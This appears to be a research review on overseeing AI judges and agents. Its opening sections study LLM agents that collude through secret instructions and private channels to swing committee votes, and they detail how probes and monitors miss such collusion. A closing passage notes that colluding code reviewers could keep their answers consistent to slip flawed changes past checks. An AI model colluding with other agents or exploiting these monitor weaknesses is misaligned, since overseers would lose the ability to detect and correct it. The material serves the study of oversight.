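The study simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the unsupported option. The study also included two groups that a collusion monitor should not flag: agents that received the same instructions but refused, and agents that used a private channel for honest purposes.

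#### Scoring after the vote

A simple rule that flagged a committee if anyone voted for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the study counts collusion as successful only when every colluder votes for that option. The rule was therefore detecting the outcome that defines success, and it caught no collusion before the vote.

In a second version of the task, committees decided whether to merge flawed code. Honest committees sometimes approved it too, so even after the vote, the rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

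Mohsin and Rahman recommend scoring monitors before the vote, on both failed and successful collusion attempts. Monitors that read only the discussion have difficulty detecting collusion that early, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the wrong option before the vote. The best classifier they could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

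#### Detecting the instruction

Their strongest probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the secret instructions and private messages from the text the model processed, but kept each agent's own public messages unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe had mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that it had decided to. In repeats with two other models and with the code task, the AUROC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so most of the signal, but not all, came from the instruction.

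A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, had the same weakness. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of ordinary agents.

Defenders of these probes can reply that detecting a secret instruction is useful when the overseer can't see it, for example because an attacker inserted it. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model and gave no instruction, the strongest probe still separated those agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set in the earlier experiments, it also flagged 21% of the committees with honestly trained agents.

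To detect the decision to collude, they trained a probe on agents that all received the same instructions and chose freely whether to do so. After they removed the instructions, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, whom an overseer also cannot distinguish from colluders by their votes. These false alarms occurred because the probe responded more to private agreement than to hidden intent.

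All these colluders learned their goal from instructions or training examples, and agents that start to collude on their own may behave differently. Rose and colleagues found that probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to spontaneous collusion. On one set of spontaneous cases, the strongest probe in Mohsin and Rahman's study did no better than guessing, while a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

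### How many alarms would be true

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but the value of an alarm also depends on how common collusion is. Suppose that one group of agents in 1,000 is colluding, and that an overseer uses the probe that catches 45% of attempts. Among 1,000 groups, the expected number of true alarms is 0.45. The other 999 groups produce 9.99 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

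0.45 / (0.45 + 9.99) = 0.043,

or about 4%. The share changes with the assumptions:

| Monitor | Attempts caught | False-alarm rate | Groups that collude | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| The same probe, stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 19% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 31% |
| Probe that mostly detects instructions | 86% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |

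Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more attempts, even though the stricter threshold misses three-quarters of the attempts. The false-alarm rate may be higher in practice than stated. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the instruction-detecting probe between the committee and code tasks without resetting its threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and to 4% in the other. At 4%, only about 1% of alarms from the probe in the first row would be true.

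An alarm is still useful for deciding where to look, because it raises the probability of collusion from 0.1% to about 4%. If separating the agents then produced a result ten times as likely under collusion as without it, the probability would rise to about 31%, provided that result was independent of the alarm. Running a similar probe again would add much less, because honest coordinators that triggered the first alarm would probably trigger the next one too.

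Investigating about ten flagged groups also takes far less work than investigating all 1,000. But the overseer would have to treat each flagged group as probably innocent, and the alarm would miss 55% of colluding groups.

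## What evidence from outside the votes adds

An overseer needs evidence beyond the votes to find, or even count, the 12 flawed changes that both reviewers pass. Some of it can come from asking the reviewers further questions, but the rest has to come from tests or from people.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

An overseer can know that exactly one of two opposing claims is true without knowing which. Gorbett and colleagues use this to find shared errors without labels. They show each judge the two claims separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both has made a mistake. If two judges each accept both, the overseer knows they have accepted the same false claim, even without knowing which one it is.

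Suppose two judges consider 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both judges also accept the true claim. The overseer can count these 6 contradictions without an answer key, and so knows that false agreement is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A judge that treats 61 as greater than 72 will also reject the claim that 61 is less than 72, so its two answers are consistent but both wrong.

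No method can guarantee a higher minimum from the votes alone. To see why, suppose both judges accept only the true claim in 80 of the remaining pairs and accept no claim in common in the last 10.

| Claims that both judges accept | Pairs | Fewest possible shared errors | Most possible shared errors | Actual shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exactly one claim | 84 | 0 | 84 | 4 |
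| Neither claim | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 6 | 90 | 10 |

If both judges accept both claims in a pair, they share an error whichever claim is false. If there is only one claim that both accept, they share an error only if that claim is false, and the votes would be the same either way. Which claim is false in one pair doesn't limit which can be false in another, so all 84 such shared claims could be true, or all 84 could be false. The votes are consistent with any number of shared errors from 6 to 90, and a method that guaranteed at least 7 would sometimes be wrong.

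An overseer could ask a code reviewer whether a change contains a bug and, in a separate session, whether it is free of bugs. A reviewer that tends to say yes would contradict itself by answering yes to both. But a reviewer that hasn't noticed the bug would give consistent answers, no to the first question and yes to the second. If the two reviewers miss their 12 shared flaws this way, this method would find none of them.

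Evidence from outside the votes is better at catching judges that accept too much. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes one way to create such a judge by accident. When most of the examples in a judge's prompt were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 29.5 percentage points above human consensus on one video question-answering benchmark and 19.5 points above it on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no comparable effect.

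#### How much the floor catches

Gorbett and colleagues calculated the floor for pairs of models on four datasets. They used both the models' own yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a standard fitted classifier. The table shows how much of the actual false agreement the floor certified.

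| Source of the verdicts | Simple statements | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Models' answers, yes-bias removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes, trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic probes, trained on both claims | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| Logistic probes, trained on one claim | 98% | 62% | 60% | 59% |

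The high figures in the first row come largely from the models' bias toward answering yes. To correct for this, Gorbett and colleagues raised each model's acceptance threshold until the model accepted as many claims as its mass-mean probe did. The floor then missed most of the false agreement on three of the four datasets.

The last two rows show that logistic probes trained on both claims of each pair contradicted themselves less, so the floor certified a smaller share of their shared errors. A low floor can therefore mean either that the judges share few errors or that their errors are consistent, which is a problem for anyone who trains judges to be consistent.

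With yes-bias removed, the median share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37% across the three harder datasets. Without labels, the floor could certify a false share of between 2% and 11%. On simple statements, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false.

The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from existing datasets, but an overseer would have to write new ones. If both claims could be true, for example because a rule is ambiguous, accepting both would not prove an error.

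### Showing the same answer in two forms

Some consistent errors do become visible if the overseer varies something that should not matter. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, apply this to judges that compare two answers and may favour the more elaborate one. Leaving aside the order of the answers, they model the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B)))).

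Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is the judge's bias towards elaboration. If every elaborate answer were better by δ and c were smaller by δ, all the probabilities would stay the same, so more comparisons would not help separate quality from bias.

Xu and colleagues solve this by showing the judge the same content in both forms. Quality is then equal and cancels out, leaving only c. If the judge picks the elaborate version 80% of the time, c is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini picked the elaborate version every time. The same method could help determine whether the three judges in the earlier example preferred answer A because it was better or because they all liked long answers.

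An overseer can test for a bias by comparing two versions of an answer only if they already suspect that bias and can vary what triggers it without changing the answer's quality. For example, they can't write a second version of a code change to test for a blind spot they haven't thought of.

Where rewriting is impractical, Xu and colleagues use at least 10 trusted labels to decide whether correcting for elaboration would help. In 6,000 decisions, this rule never turned the correction on wrongly, although given their sample, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The correction helped five cheap judges considerably but did nothing for frontier models, which showed little of this bias.

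### Reading the models' activations

A model's activations may contain information that its answer leaves out, so two models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with their 15 models on five datasets. Probes reduced false agreement, from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1% with mass-mean probes. The table splits each rate into the two terms of the false-agreement formula.

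| Source of the verdicts | Overlap if errors were independent | Extra from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Answers, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first column of figures, which depends only on how often each judge errs. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers, but their errors were no less correlated (0.28 for mass-mean probes, compared with 0.25 for the matched answers). The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. Mass-mean probes halved false agreement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but did slightly worse than the answers on questions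 about a passage.

#### Ranking the agreed claims

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on both models' activations to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 when the training and test claims came from the same dataset, but fell to about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen.

On simple statements, a person who checked the 10% of jointly accepted claims that the detector ranked as most suspicious would have found 78% of the false ones, compared with 38% using a detector trained on other datasets. In 67 of 428 tests on new data, the mass-mean version did worse than guessing, so following its ranking would have led the person away from the errors.

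The second model added nothing to the detector, which performed slightly better when it used only the better model's activations than when it used both models'. Ordinary probes trained to recognise true claims performed better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. An overseer who wants to find errors that two judges share may therefore do better to look for a more accurate judge than to study how the two agree.

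A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks a claim as suspicious if either probe came close to rejecting it. Its AUROC was 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. When the score was used to select 10% of the accepted claims for checking, 23% of those selected were false, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random.

An overseer who checked a random tenth of the 824 changes that the code reviewers jointly accepted would find about 1 of the 12 flaws. Mass-mean detectors trained on other datasets found between 11% and 39% of false agreements from checking the same share, which would be 1 to 5 flaws if the rates carried over to code. To use such a detector, the overseer would need access to the reviewers' activations, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide.

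### Checking the judges against an anchor

An external anchor, such as an executable test, can expose errors that all the judges consistently make. But anchors have errors too, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that these are easy to mistake for the judges' errors.

Suppose three judges all correctly score an answer at 7, but the anchor wrongly gives it 5. Measured against the anchor, every judge has overrated the answer by 2. If judge j's true error is eⱼ and the anchor's error is η, the judge's apparent error is eⱼ − η. The same η enters every judge's apparent error, so for two judges i and j,

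Cov(eᵢ − η, eⱼ − η) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + Var(η),

provided that the anchor's errors are unrelated to the judges'. Like any error common to all the judges, η leaves their disagreement unchanged.

This can badly distort an audit. Suppose four judges have independent errors with variance 1, and the anchor's errors have variance 0.5. Each judge's apparent error then has variance 1.5, and any two have covariance 0.5, so the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.33. The formula for effective votes then gives two votes for a panel that is worth four.

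#### Two anchors

Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors and measure one judge's error against each:

Cov(eᵢ − η₁, eⱼ − η₂) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) − Cov(eᵢ, η₂) − Cov(η₁, eⱼ) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. In the example, the overseer would correctly find no correlation. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625. With one anchor, the estimate rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as they added noise to the anchor, but with two anchors it stayed at about 0.62.

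The correction fails if the anchors are not independent. If they share errors only with each other, the judges look more correlated than they are, but if they share the judges' errors, the correction removes real correlation. For example, if both anchors made half of the judges' common error, the calculation would detect only a quarter of that error's variance. Two more language models would therefore be poor anchors. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

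Real anchors can disagree substantially with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that were not part of the panel. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. An exact anchor can also be useless if every answer fails it. On HumanEval, none of the generator's programs passed the tests, so the tests could not distinguish better programs from worse ones.

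Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the variance of the panel's error. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics questions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate was 0.017. The limit was valid but too loose to be useful, and an informative one would have required about 100,000 pairs.

Some evidence that appears to come from outside the votes includes model verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge on 54 code directories. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this weakness. If the labelling model and the judge overlooked the same problem, their agreement would count as evidence that the judge was right.

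Executable tests are attractive for checking code because they don't work like a language model. A failing test is usually good evidence of a flaw, but a passing one shows only that the code handles the cases someone thought to test. All the wrong patches in the study by Shen and colleagues had passed such tests. If an AI agent also writes the tests, it may leave out the same cases that the reviewers overlook.

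### Auditing the changes that both judges accept

Human reviewers often see only the disputed changes, which works well for settling disputes but gives a poor measure of how reliable the judges are.

Suppose a human correctly settles every dispute between the two code reviewers, and the team assumes the reviewers are right whenever they agree. If the reviewers' errors on flawed changes have a correlation of 0.5, the team would count about 90 flaws, made up of 74 changes that both flag and 16 disputed ones. Each reviewer would appear to catch 82 of those 90, or 91%, although the true rate is 80%. With independent errors, each would appear to catch 84%. The apparent rate is higher when the reviewers share more misses because the team leaves flaws that both miss out of its count.

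A similar procedure in medical research, called discrepancy analysis, uses a further test to settle the cases where two tests disagree. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives the procedure as an example of how bias arises when researchers know the truth only for an unrepresentative subset of cases.

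The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreed changes too. Among the changes that both reviewers accept, about 0.5% are flawed if their errors are independent and 1.5% if the correlation is 0.5. The usual formula for the number of labels needed to tell these rates apart, at 5% significance and with 80% power, is

n = (1.96√(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.84√(0.015 × 0.985))² / (0.015 − 0.005)² ≈ 579.

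The formula gives 606 with the unrounded flaw rates. It is only approximate when flaws are this rare, but an exact calculation for a one-sided test gives a similar answer. The overseer could check 600 accepted changes and conclude that the flaw rate is above 0.5% if at least seven are flawed. This test would give a false alarm about 3% of the time if the true rate were 0.5%, and would detect a rate of 1.5% about 80% of the time.

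The reviewers jointly accept only about 820 of every 1,000 changes, so an audit of 600 would cover nearly three-quarters of them. A team would do better to spread the audit over time, for example by checking 60 accepted changes in each of ten batches.

Much smaller audits can still rule out a high flaw rate. If 112 of the 824 accepted changes were flawed, as in one of the earlier explanations of the votes, a random sample of 30 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one flawed change. If an overseer checks 300 changes and finds no flaws, the flaw rate is probably below 1%.

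These calculations assume that the human auditors don't share the reviewers' blind spots. False alarms also matter when flaws are rare. If auditors wrongly rejected 1% of sound changes, they would report about six nonexistent flaws in a sample of 600. Reviewers with independent errors would then appear to let through 1.5% instead of 0.5%, which is the difference the audit was meant to detect. A second person should therefore check every flaw the audit finds, which takes little work because there are few of them.

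### How far judges can reduce the number of labels

An overseer could also use a judge's verdicts to make a small number of human labels go further. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference. For a single code reviewer, it works like this:

1. The reviewer checks all the changes and flags 12.5% of them.
2. Humans label a random sample and find that the reviewer's flagging rate there is 2.5 percentage points above the true flaw rate.
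3. The overseer subtracts 2.5 from 12.5, which gives an estimated prevalence of 10%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but a better judge makes it more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with a pass-or-flag judge, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the code reviewer, ρ² is 0.46 and the limit is 1.86, so at best 54 labels can do the work of 100.

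Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of labels needed, because ρ² is then at most 0.5. For example, suppose a coding agent gets 900 of 1,000 changes right, and a judge flags all 100 flawed changes but also 100 sound ones. The judge makes as many errors as the agent, and its verdicts reduce the labels needed by 44%. The overseer still has to estimate how often the judge is wrong, which is hard for the same reason as estimating the agent's error rate.

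A judge can match the truth most of the time without reducing the number of ground-truth labels needed. If 10% of changes should be flagged, a judge that flags a random 10% would match the truth on 82% of changes, but its verdicts would be no help. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges almost always reduced the labels needed by less than half. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

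A judge that is much better than the model it assesses can save more. If it makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. In an example from Kim (2026), *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, where ρ² is 0.7, a study that would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs 65 if a judge rates 2,000 items. Sampling more heavily where the judge is less reliable reduced the number of human ratings by at most a further 13% in Kim's calculations.

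None of this reduces the 600 labels for the changes that both reviewers accept. Every change in that group has the same two verdicts, so the verdicts don't correlate with whether a change is flawed. The judges' confidence might help if it were lower on the flawed changes, as the probes' confidence was in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

### Comparing the costs and failures

| Evidence | Cost for 1,000 changes | What it can show | How it fails |
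|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite claims | About $190 for a second set of reviews by two strong judges | A minimum rate of shared error | Misses consistent errors |
| External anchors | Low for existing tests, high for new ones | How strongly the judges' errors correlate | Anchors may be noisy or share the judges' errors |
| Human labels on agreed changes | 150 hours for 600 labels at 15 minutes each | The flaw rate among accepted changes | Needs many labels when flaws are rare, and humans also make mistakes |

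Asking judges about both a claim and its opposite is easy enough to do routinely. If the judges often contradict themselves, the overseer can fix the prompt or replace a judge before collecting human labels. But good judges seldom contradict themselves, so the method is least informative about them.

An anchor is most useful where it can check every change, as an automated test can. Human labels cover fewer changes but can expose a kind of flaw that nobody wrote a test for. A team can have people check every disputed change, as usual, plus a random tenth of the accepted ones, and count each flaw found in the random sample as ten. The resulting count will be right on average but imprecise, since a random tenth of the 824 accepted changes would miss all 12 flaws more than a quarter of the time.

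Random audits also work against collusion, whereas opposite claims don't, because colluding reviewers can keep their answers consistent. If two reviewers agree to pass 11 flawed changes and humans check a random tenth of the accepted changes, the humans have about a 69% chance of seeing at least one of the 11. This holds only if the reviewers can't predict which changes the humans will check.
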